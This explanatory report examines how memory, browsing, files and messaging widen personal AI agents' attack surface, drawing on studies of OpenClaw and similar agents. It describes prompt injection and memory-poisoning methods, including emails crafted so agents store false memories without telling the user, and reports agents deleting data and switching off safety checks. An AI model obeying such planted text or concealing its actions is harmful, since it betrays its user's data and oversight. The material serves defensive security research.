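# How memory, browser control, file access and messaging widen the attack surface of personal AI agents

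## What a personal agent is and how its attack surface is counted

A personal agent is a program that uses a language model to act for one person on that person's accounts, devices and files over weeks or months. It answers email, fills in web forms, moves calendar entries and edits documents, often while its user is asleep or busy. In *nanoMuse*, a report on an open-source agent of this kind, Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026) also require the program to keep a log of what it did and a list of the permissions it holds, so that it can be held accountable afterwards. Large companies began offering such agents to consumers in September 2026.

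The access that makes an agent like this useful also makes it worth attacking. A system's attack surface is the set of ways an outsider can get input into it, extract data from it or make it act. Each capability a user switches on changes that surface, some far more than others.

### The working loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers add ordinary software, usually called the runtime or harness, that carries out the instructions in the model's output.

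Suppose a user asks the agent to find a time for the boiler service and put it in the calendar. The runtime assembles a long text called the context, which contains the maker's standing instructions, the agent's saved notes about the user, the recent conversation, a description of each available tool, and the request. The model continues that text with some reasoning and then a structured request for one tool, for instance a search of the inbox for "boiler". The runtime runs the search and adds the result, the full text of three emails, to the end of the context. The model receives the longer text and produces its next request, perhaps to check the calendar for Thursday. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply to the user instead of a tool request. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, describe this as a repeating sequence of thought,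 action and observation.

The model accesses the inbox and calendar only through the runtime, which uses the user's own credentials, so requests look legitimate to the mail provider whatever prompted them. Anything a tool returns enters the same context as the user's request.

A chatbot with no tools can also produce bad output when someone gives it misleading text, but that output has no effect beyond the screen until a person acts on it. In an agent, the runtime acts on the output directly. Chatbots also tend to wait for a question, whereas a personal agent can start a session by itself at a set time and finish a whole chain of actions before the user looks.

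A personal agent runs the same loop as an agent that does a single job, so the difference between them is less obvious. Liu and colleagues trace the development of agents from Siri and Alexa, which answered a question and waited for the next, through AutoGPT, which let the loop run unattended, to hosted products such as OpenAI's Operator, which worked in a browser in the company's cloud while the user watched. All of these carried out tasks and were not tied to a particular user. When such a task ends, its working context usually ends too, including anything harmful in it. A personal agent keeps its accounts connected and carries persistent state (files and settings that survive a session and shape later ones) from one week to the next, so a bad instruction can remain after the task that introduced it has ended.

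### The products at the end of 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025, runs on a computer or server that the user controls. A central program, the gateway, links it to chat services including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage, according to Jin and colleagues, and the agent's tools cover files, web browsing and messaging. Users can extend it with skills, installable packages of instructions, sometimes with executable code, that teach the agent a task. Outside developers write many of these skills and distribute them through a catalogue called ClawHub.

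Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Each user gets a virtual machine, a private computer simulated in Meta's data centres, with its own browser. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, people reach the agent through an app or WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Liu and colleagues read a copy of the standing instructions that Meta gives the model and found that a paired phone also supplies contacts, calendar entries and location. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Muse was available only in the United States at launch, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

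OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reported that each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, can work directly on its owner's laptop. Users can reach the same agent by text message or in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, noted that it carries context between them. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that dots could now also sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the United States were getting Wallet, a feature for making purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

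An agent's attack surface depends partly on where it runs. An OpenClaw installation on someone's everyday laptop shares the machine with everything else stored there, while a machine in Meta's or OpenAI's cloud starts empty and holds what the user connects or the agent collects. Each connection reduces that advantage. An agent with full access to a mail account can forward the same messages from a data centre as from a laptop, and permission to work on the owner's laptop gives a cloud agent access to the local files too. Both companies place a separate check between the agent and its more sensitive actions (Meta's is called Sentinel and OpenAI's is called auto-review), so the agent cannot always act freely on a connected account.

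### Counting the ways in

Security researchers were measuring attack surfaces well before anyone built agents on large language models. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing two versions of a system by their attack opportunities. Researchers had previously counted bugs in the code or published vulnerability reports. Howard, Pincus and Wing applied their method to seven versions of Windows. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) judged those early measurements ad hoc and formally defined a system's attack surface.

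In their model a system sits in an environment made up of other systems, a shared data store and one user, and that user is the adversary. The system's attack surface is then a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points. These are the methods, meaning callable pieces of the program, that receive data from the environment or send data out to it.
- C is the set of channels, the connections that an attacker uses to reach the system, such as a network socket on a mail server.
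- I is the set of untrusted data items. These are lasting objects such as files, cookies and database records that the system reads or writes and that the adversary can also get at.

The definition includes the last set because an attacker can write to a file long before the system reads it. It also covers indirect entry points, which are methods that don't take input from outside the system themselves but receive data from a method that does. For example, when a web server's login page passes a typed name to an authentication module, that module is an indirect entry point.

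Simply counting the members of each set would mislead, since some matter much more than others. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each one a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it:

der = damage potential ÷ effort

A method that runs with an administrator's privileges scores higher than one that runs with an ordinary user's, and a method open to anyone scores higher than one that requires a login. The measurement is three separate sums of these ratios, one each for methods, channels and data, so one mail server can score worse than another on channels but better on data.

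The result indicates how easily and how badly an attacker could exploit any flaws in a system, not how many flaws there are. A program with a large attack surface may have very few. The measure excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. The researchers say their 2007 measurements were too low because they had no tool that could trace the indirect entry points automatically.

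These categories apply fairly directly to agents. An agent's tools correspond to methods, its links to WhatsApp or a mail provider are channels, and its memory files, saved documents and installed skills are data items that an outsider may have contributed to. Work on agents uses "entry point" more loosely than the 2007 paper does, for any channel through which untrusted content reaches the agent. Untrusted content is text or images that someone other than the user created or could have altered. An outlet, the counterpart of an exit point, is a channel through which the agent can pass information or actions to others. A store holds private information that the agent can read.

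Jin and colleagues list who might attack OpenClaw through those entry points: a stranger sending a message over a connected chat service, a participant in a public channel, the author of a web page, document or email that the agent retrieves, the developer of a malicious skill, a device that impersonates one of the user's own, and, on a shared installation, another user. Most of these attackers need no password or technical access, because they can act by writing something the agent will come across.

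### Surface and reach

Attack surface is different from reach, which is everything the agent can read, change, send or spend with its permissions. Connecting a new inbox adds to the attack surface because anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the agent. Adding a payment card extends only the agent's reach, since nobody can write to a card, but it increases the harm an attacker could do through any existing opening.

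The 2007 ratio has room for both ideas, with damage potential on top and ease of entry underneath, but it needs an adjustment before it fits an agent. In a conventional server, an attacker who takes over a method gains the privileges of that method. In an agent, text that arrives through the calendar can lead to a request for the mail tool, because the model picks each next step from the full list of tools. Unless something in the runtime prevents it, every entry point leads to the agent's whole reach. With R for reach and e₁, e₂ and so on for the effort each entry point demands, a rough exposure figure is

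R × (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + …)

An agent with a reach of 10 and two entry points, a public inbox with an effort of 1 and an invitation-only shared folder with an effort of 4, has an exposure of 10 × (1/1 + 1/4), or 12.5. Letting it browse the open web, at an effort of 1, adds another term inside the brackets and raises the exposure to 22.5. Giving the original agent a payment card that raises its reach to 15 doesn't change the sum in the brackets, and the exposure becomes 18.75. The numbers are arbitrary and useful only for comparison, which is also how Manadhata and colleagues intended their own metric to be used. The formula also assumes that no check stands between reading and acting. Browsing adds an entry point while the card increases the agent's reach, so removing the card later leaves every entry point open.

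A single capability can give attackers a way in, extend what the agent can reach or do, or both. Email is the clearest case because products let users separate reading from sending. Meta, for example, lets people choose whether Muse can only read their mail or can also send it. Permission to read gives strangers a way in and adds years of correspondence to the agent's reach. Permission to send from an account the agent cannot read adds an outlet but no entry point. Most people will want both, since an assistant that can read mail but not reply is of limited use. Subscribing the agent to a public news feed has the opposite effect to giving it a payment card, because it lets in strangers' text without giving the agent anything private or valuable.

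### Why text can take control

Most attacks on agents through these entry points use prompt injection, in which the agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an association of AI developers, attributes the weakness to the lack of clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In the brief's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden text that directs the user's agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them.

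A user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The runtime fetches the new messages and adds them to the context. One of them contains a paragraph addressed to the agent. If the attack works, the model responds with a search for sensitive messages instead of a summary, then with a request to send what the search found. Every step uses a tool that the user authorised, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break any encryption.

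Conventional computers have long had a defence against the equivalent problem. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a single bit in the processor, the privileged state bit, that determines whether the running program may change the limits on what memory it can use. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor program at the same moment. The hardware check does not depend on how persuasive a piece of data might look to a human reader.

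A language model has no such processor bit. It receives the maker's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and it uses all of them to predict what comes next. Developers try to separate these sources within the text. The copy of Muse's instructions that Liu and colleagues read places external content between markers and states that nothing the model reads can reassign it. Developers also train models to rank a system's instructions above text from third parties. These measures make a given injection less likely to succeed, but they can't enforce the distinction as the processor bit does, because the markers are themselves part of the text and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them. The model also can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because a user may ask it to follow some of them, such as the directions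 in a landlord's email.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

Programs misused their own authority on someone else's behalf long before prompt injection existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there to record usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

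The compiler had the right to access that file, though the user did not, and it had no way to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Hardy attributes the problem to authority that comes from two sources with nothing to keep them apart. An agent's situation is much the same. It holds its user's permissions but also reads text from strangers, and its tool requests carry those permissions whether the user or a stranger prompted them.

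In the story, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it. It became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. To spot the problem, that person would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. This is especially relevant to agents that gain capabilities one by one. An agent that summarises web pages may be harmless for months, but connecting a mail account changes what an attacker can achieve through a hostile web page, even though the browsing itself has not changed.

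Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics using its own reference and the debugging output using one supplied by the user. A user without access to the billing file would have no reference to it to supply, so the trick would fail. This is harder to arrange for a language model. The sender of an email has supplied no permissions, so an action prompted by the email should also fail, but an ordinary runtime doesn't record which sentence in the context led to which tool request.

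Least privilege is the older and blunter rule. Saltzer and Schroeder state that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from accidents or errors. They add that this leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Tymshare's compiler broke the rule because it needed to write to one file but had permission to write to a whole directory. Narrower permission would have saved the billing records, but it would not have cured the confusion, because a user could still have named the statistics file and destroyed it.

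It also assumes that someone can say what the job is. That is possible for a compiler, but a personal agent's work changes by the hour, and both Muse and dots look for things to do without being asked. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions when a specific task needs them and revoking them straight afterwards, but concedes that this is a poor fit for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. People want personal agents for exactly this kind of work.

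### Attacks, mistakes and flaws

An agent's access can harm its user even without an attacker. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted data of hers after she gave it access to her email, which Axios recalled in its report on the launch of Muse. No outsider was involved, and the agent had permission to delete things but used it in a way she did not want.

Conventional software flaws are a separate cause. Jin and colleagues include path traversal among the attacks on OpenClaw's file tool. In this old technique, a specially written file name leads a program outside the folder it should stay in. They also consider a device that impersonates one of the user's own when it connects to the gateway. Flaws and attacks overlap somewhat, because an outsider usually has to exploit such a flaw for it to do harm. Unlike prompt injection, these flaws are in the code around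 the model, so even a model that resists every injection would not stop the gateway from admitting an impostor.

These failures need different remedies. Training a model to resist injected instructions does not fix a faulty file check, and patching the file check does not stop an agent from misunderstanding a request to tidy up. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the potential damage from any agent failure grows with the permissions a user has granted, and that an injection with little effect on a tightly confined agent could expose private data if the agent can read the whole file system and use stored credentials. Limiting what an agent can access and do is therefore the one measure that helps whatever the cause, but it also makes the agent less useful.

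An older definition of a security violation fits agents well. Saltzer and Schroeder divide violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification and the unauthorised denial of its use, where "unauthorised" means contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information. By this definition, an action taken through a valid login can still be a violation. The forwarded inbox and the deleted data both qualify, although each time the agent used access that its user had given it.

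### The five capabilities

The table below lists each capability separately, as people commonly use it. Most capabilities fill more than one role, and an agent that combines a store, an entry point and an outlet has what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The table omits payment because it mainly adds to an agent's reach.

| Capability | Entry point | Store | Outlet | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
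| Memory across sessions | Yes, with a delay | Yes | No | Text saved in one session enters the context of later ones |
| Browser operation | Yes | Yes, once signed in | Yes | Strangers write web pages; saved logins open private accounts; forms and web requests carry data out |
| File access and running programs | Yes | Yes | Only with a shared folder or a network connection | Downloaded documents and skills bring in outside text; folders hold private records |
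| Calendars and scheduled work | Yes | Yes | Yes, through invitations | Outsiders can send invitations; entries show where the user will be; scheduled runs start with no user present |
| Email and messaging | Yes | Yes | Yes, with permission to send | Anyone with the address can write; the archive is private; replies reach other people |

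## Memory across sessions

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. A personal agent remembers that its user prefers morning flights because the runtime saved that preference as text and put it back in the context. An agent's memory is ordinary stored text, so an attacker can benefit from reading it or adding to it.

### How an agent remembers

OpenClaw keeps its memory as plain text files in a folder called the workspace. These files hold facts about the user, as well as the rules and persona that shape how the agent behaves.

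| File | Contents | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Rules for the agent's behaviour | Start of every session |
| SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | The agent's persona and values | Start of every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Start of a session, unless OpenClaw has marked it untrusted |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Start of a session, unless OpenClaw has marked it untrusted |
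| Daily notes, one or more per date | Observations and summaries from the day's work | Mostly when the agent searches for them |
| DREAMS.md | A log of changes to long-term memory | Never; it is for the user to read |

According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a remark becomes a lasting memory in stages. If the user mentions that the boiler engineer has to come in by the side gate, the agent adds this to the day's note as it works. When the conversation grows too long for the context, the runtime replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Just before compaction, it runs an extra turn, hidden from the user, in which the model saves anything important to the same note. Later, a scheduled job called dreaming goes through the notes. Fixed rules score each candidate on signals such as how often the agent has looked it up and in how many different searches, and drop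 those that score too low. A model then merges the rest, including the remark about the side gate, into MEMORY.md, which is loaded at the start of later sessions.

The agent's file tool can also write to the workspace directly, and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* notes that the standard instructions encourage the agent to record lasting facts as it works. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes four channels into an agent's memory: an explicit instruction to save something, a standing instruction in the system prompt, compaction, and the conversion of past experience into a reusable procedure. The last three operate without anyone asking the agent to save a particular fact.

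Daily notes normally stay out of the context until the agent looks for them. But when the user opens a session with the bare command /new or /reset, the notes for today and yesterday load automatically. Something the agent noted down from a web page yesterday could therefore return without a search.

### A record of the person

A few months of this produces a detailed account of someone's life. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that infostealer malware, which copies passwords and keys from infected computers, had taken an OpenClaw user's files, including the cryptographic keys that pair devices with the agent, the gateway's access token and the persona file. Hudson Rock, the security company that reported the theft, said the malware had also taken the memory files, which "likely" held daily logs, private messages and upcoming calendar events. It inferred those contents from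 the persona file, which contained an instruction to be bold about reading and organising things. The malware had apparently been looking for ordinary credentials. A user can replace a stolen key in minutes but has no such remedy when the stolen files describe their medical history or daily routine.

Memories can also leak through the agent's own channels, as Claude's did through web links. Even without an attacker, they can surface in the wrong context. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* gives the example of a user who asks for a physical therapist and later applies for disability accommodations. The agent then brings up the earlier request in a discussion of insurance. The brief also warns that agents may store things the user never told them, such as a tendency to spend impulsively when the calendar is full.

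Much of this comes from how agents search their memories. The usual method converts the request and each stored memory into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The runtime then scores each memory m against the request q by the angle between them:

S(q, m) = (q · m) ÷ (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The few notes with the highest scores go into the context. The score measures how similar two texts are, so a request to move Thursday's meeting can bring in a note about Thursday's hospital appointment.

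*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and three memory frameworks on 200 cases of this kind, using another model to grade how much an irrelevant memory influenced each answer. On OpenClaw, the failure rate was 2.0% with GPT-5.1, 25.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 35.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 79.5% with the small open model Qwen-3-8B. So a capable model can ignore most irrelevant memories, though some capable models don't. These failures are in the agent's answers, and a leak would also require a channel through which the information reaches another person.

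Irrelevant memories also affected actions. In 105 further cases, the researchers checked whether remembered personal traits, such as impatience, led models to change safety settings in unrelated work, for instance by turning off validation or removing an approval step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 22.9% of these cases without memory and 77.1% with OpenClaw's memory. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose only from 28.6% to 37.1%.

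The proposed remedy, MemGate, is a small neural network that sits between the memory search and the model. For each pair of request and memory, it produces a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies the memory's vector by it before scoring. In a made-up example with two dimensions, one for appointments and one for health, the request to move a meeting is (3, 1) and the hospital note is (3, 4), so their similarity is 0.82. A mask of (0.1, 1) reduces the note's appointment value, changing the note to (0.3, 4). This lowers the similarity to 0.39, and a memory about the meeting itself would now outrank the note.

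With GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, MemGate reduced irrelevant-memory failures from 27.0% to 3.5%. The score on a general test of long-term memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter still let useful memories through. When a malicious user had planted innocent-looking memories, such as a fictional project, to make a later harmful request seem justified, MemGate reduced the share of such requests the agent went along with from 16.8% to 4.4%. A false note about refunds might be harder to filter out, since it is relevant to a request about refunds.

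### One write, many sessions

An ordinary prompt injection has to be in the context when it acts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* points out that memory poisoning requires only one successful write. The runtime itself then adds the attacker's text to later sessions, alongside things the user actually said.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured the effect on a working agent in April 2026. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, Stripe and the local file system. The accounts and email recipients were their own, and Stripe was in test mode. They divided the agent's persistent state into three kinds:

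- Knowledge is what the agent has recorded as fact, mainly in MEMORY.md.
- Identity covers the persona, the user's profile and the behavioural rules, in SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md.
- Capability is the set of installed skills, including any scripts they contain.

In one knowledge attack, the researchers had the agent record that it routinely issued a batch of refunds. A later request for "the usual refund pass" triggered real refunds, although an unpoisoned agent would have questioned the request. An identity attack added an attacker's web address to the user's profile as a backup location. When a later message asked the agent to back up its settings, it uploaded the credentials to that address. In a capability attack, a skill that looked up internet addresses also contained a hidden command to delete the workspace. The skill gave the user the right answer while the command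 deleted the agent's memory, persona and skills.

Six of the 12 harmful outcomes involved leaked private data, and the other six involved damage that is hard to undo, such as cancelled subscriptions or a forged contract termination. The researchers tested each model on 88 cases: 12 with no poisoning, 24 with poisoned knowledge, 26 with poisoned identity and 26 with poisoned skills. The injection and the request that triggered it took place in separate sessions, except in 12 knowledge cases, which used a false context planted within a single conversation. The researchers ran every case five times and averaged the results.

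An attack counted as successful if the agent took concrete action towards the harmful outcome without asking for confirmation. The researchers looked for outside evidence, such as an email arriving or Stripe confirming a refund. A refusal, a question or a stall counted as a defence. This scoring is generous to the agent, since a user may well say yes to a plausible question.

| State poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
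|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Newer models from the same three companies have since superseded all four.

An attack succeeded only if its content was stored and the agent then acted on it. Wang and colleagues measured the two steps separately. To measure the second step for attacks on MEMORY.md and the identity files, which made up half of the poisoned cases, they placed the poisoned content in the files beforehand. In the other half, the content was certain to be stored, so the second-step rate is the overall success rate. Each cell below gives the share of injections stored, then the share of harmful requests carried out once the poisoned content was in place.

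| Model | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% / 89.2% | 89.2% / 93.1% | 100% / 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% / 88.3% | 85.4% / 91.5% | 100% / 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% / 84.2% | 96.2% / 76.2% | 100% / 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.5% / 60.0% | 65.4% / 60.8% | 100% / 55.4% |

The 100% for capability is true by definition, because installing a skill puts its contents in the workspace. The knowledge column is more worrying, because agents hardly ever declined to write down a false fact, presumably because noting things down looks harmless. Agents, especially Opus 4.6, were more careful with their own rules and persona.

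The test harness sent the poisoning messages over Telegram, the channel the owner uses to talk to the agent. The results therefore show what happens once an attacker can message the agent through that channel. They provide little evidence of how hard it is to gain that access, which matters for judging real risk.

### Poisoning by email

Three months later, in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows the user's email address, sends one message and gets no feedback. For the attack to succeed, the message must cause the agent to store a false memory, the agent's reply must not reveal this, and the memory must change what the agent does in a later session.

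The researchers built a benchmark of 108 cases covering health and safety, money, the accuracy of information, cybersecurity and disrupted work. Each case places one hostile email among harmless ones on a real mail server. They trained a language model called MemGhost to write the hostile emails. It learned by trial and error against a stand-in agent on the researchers' own computers, and was rewarded when the agent stored a memory without mentioning it. They used 52 cases for training and the other 56 for testing.

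Each figure below is the share of test cases in which all three conditions held. Background means a scheduled run, and foreground means the user had asked the agent to check the mail.

| Model | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
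| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Simple handwritten injections never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A developer who tested only with these injections would have concluded that both models were safe.

MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases, but it tended to include its working in the visible reply, where a user could notice the problem. The problem would be harder to notice with a model that left its working out of the reply. The gap between storing a false memory and acting on it was largest in the cybersecurity cases, which the researchers attribute to the models' safety training.

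One design choice inflates the success rates for the last step. The researchers started with 200 candidate cases and kept only those in which a false memory, inserted by hand, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The rates therefore describe false memories already known to work, at least on that model. The filter did not affect whether an email could get a memory stored or keep it hidden, steps that earlier work had mostly taken for granted.

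Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which screens incoming text for injections, missed 91.6% of the hostile emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still stored the false memory 49.1% of the time. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of what an agent did, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK.

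### Is the model or the architecture at fault?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and not specific to any model. Their main evidence is that poisoning raised the attack success rate for every model they tested, more than threefold even for Opus 4.6. If they are right, users can't expect a better model to fix the weakness.

The paper's figures support this only in part. Opus 4.6 with a poisoned identity carried out 33.1% of the harmful actions, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with nothing poisoned. Because all four models ran on the same agent, the experiment can show that no tested model was immune, but not that the architecture is the cause.

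The results for skills are the most informative because those attacks came in two forms. When the hostile instruction was in a skill's written description, which the model reads, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time with Sonnet 4.5, 40.0% with Gemini, 35.0% with GPT-5.4 and 3.3% with Opus 4.6. When it was in a script, which the computer runs directly, the attack succeeded every time with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, 98.6% of the time with Gemini, and 77.1% with GPT-5.4, which sometimes read the script first and refused. A model's judgement can't protect against code it never reads, so for scripts the structural claim holds up well and the remedy has to be outside the model.

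Other studies have tested false memories in more varied setups than this one did. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 as the model and changed the agent around it. In background runs, their attack emails succeeded in 80.4% of cases on an agent called NanoClaw and 82.1% on another, Hermes. When they replaced OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0, a searchable database, the rate was still 85.7%. *ZoneClaw* (2026), an October study of OpenClaw-style agents, reports success rates between 53% and 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the scenario, but with only 15 trials per scenario. In one scenario, the planted memory led the agent to send information out by blind copy while the user's task went through normally.

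All of these agents let the model decide what to remember from text that strangers wrote. The vulnerability seems to come from this shared design, but how often it leads to harm depends on the model. The difference between 44.2% for Opus 4.6 and 89.2% for Sonnet 4.5 is large enough to matter to a user choosing between them.

### Learning against protection

Wang and colleagues also tested several defences, including three that added safety text to the agent's state. They tried these three only on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model. Safety facts in MEMORY.md, such as a reminder that refunds are irreversible, lowered the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 35.8%. General safety principles in AGENTS.md lowered it only to 55.0%. A skill containing a checklist to run through before any consequential action worked best. With it, knowledge attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time and identity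 attacks 9.2%, but attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The agent had to load the checklist at the start of each session. When the skill was only installed, the agent did not use it unprompted, and knowledge attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time.

As a fourth defence, the researchers protected the files with a rule that the agent must show the user any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. They then sent each model two matched sets of messages, one malicious and one containing ordinary updates such as a contact's details.

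| Model | Malicious writes accepted, before → after | Legitimate writes accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |

With the rule, agents accepted on average 5.0% of malicious writes, down from 87.0%, and about 6% of legitimate ones, down from 100%. The rule therefore stopped nearly all of the agents' learning along with the attacks. Sonnet 4.5 accepted a slightly larger share of malicious changes than of legitimate ones. Only Opus 4.6 showed much sign of telling them apart, and it still held back nine in ten legitimate updates.

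The researchers call this a trade-off between evolution and safety, and describe the agent as effectively frozen. That probably overstates the restriction. The rule told the agent to wait for approval, so many of the "blocked" updates may have been waiting for a yes that a real user could have given. In practice, the user would then have to answer a question for every new memory, and the protection would depend on the user noticing the bad one.

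A 5% success rate is riskier than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success to poison the agent's memory. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### What the operating system can stop

The model can ignore a rule in AGENTS.md, but the operating system can enforce a rule whatever the model does. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how much such enforcement helps. They define a self-state attack as one that uses the agent's own legitimate permissions to corrupt the memory, instructions or configuration that govern its later behaviour. They assumed that an injection had already succeeded and examined what happened next, using a lightweight agent modelled on OpenClaw.

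The difficulty is easy to put formally. Let π(x) stand for everything a security control can observe about an operation x, such as which account performs it, on which file and in what way. If a malicious write a and a legitimate write ℓ satisfy

π(a) = π(ℓ)

then a control that relies only on π must allow both or block both. An agent saving a false memory uses the same account, the same file and the same kind of write as an agent saving a true one.

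The researchers tried six ways of tampering with MEMORY.md: overwriting it, adding to it, emptying it, deleting it, replacing it with another file, and resetting its permissions before overwriting it. Making the file read-only stopped three of these. Giving the administrator ownership of the file stopped four, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because it controlled the folder. Three stronger mechanisms, Linux's immutable-file flag and the access-control systems AppArmor and Landlock, stopped all six. They also rejected an update that the operator had approved, so preventing tampering again meant blocking a legitimate change, even though no language model was involved in the decision.

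Detection was no more effective. The researchers ran standard monitoring tools on up to 55 attacks and on 60 ordinary runs, 32 of which included a normal change to the agent's state. Some tools could not evaluate every run.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco, which applies fixed rules to system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
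| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN, which models how processes and files interact | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| A decision tree trained on features of each write | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

Among ordinary runs, AIDE flagged exactly those in which the agent had updated itself, so it was detecting changes rather than attacks. False alarms on this scale would overwhelm a user. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, Falco's rates would produce roughly 450 false alarms for every attack it caught. The decision tree was more selective, but it could assess fewer than half of the attacks.

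Backups worked better. Using copies kept under an account the agent could not access, the researchers restored its state after all eight attacks they tried. Copies under the agent's own account were useless once the attack destroyed them too. Restoring a backup also discards whatever the agent has legitimately learned since, and someone has to know which backup predates the poisoning, which may be hard to establish after an injection that went unnoticed.

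Chen and colleagues suggest treating memory changes as a separate kind of operation, for instance by sending each update through a trusted program that has more information about it than the file system does.

### Provenance, review and second checks

The most useful thing for such a program to know is where a memory came from. A filter that judges memories by their content is easy to fool, since an attacker can write as confidently as anyone. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a simple rule instead:

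trust = min(provenance, content)

A stranger's email that reads like established fact might score 0.9 for content and 0.2 for provenance. Its overall score is the lower of the two, 0.2, however well the attacker writes.

OpenClaw now works on a similar principle. Its current memory design, newer than the one Wang and colleagues tested, labels each indexed piece of memory as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. The labels are stored in a database that the model can't alter by writing text. Once a web page or search result enters a turn, everything the agent writes for the rest of that turn counts as untrusted. Dreaming excludes untrusted candidates before a model sees them, so a planted instruction can remain in the daily notes but should never reach MEMORY.md by that route, however often the agent retrieves it.

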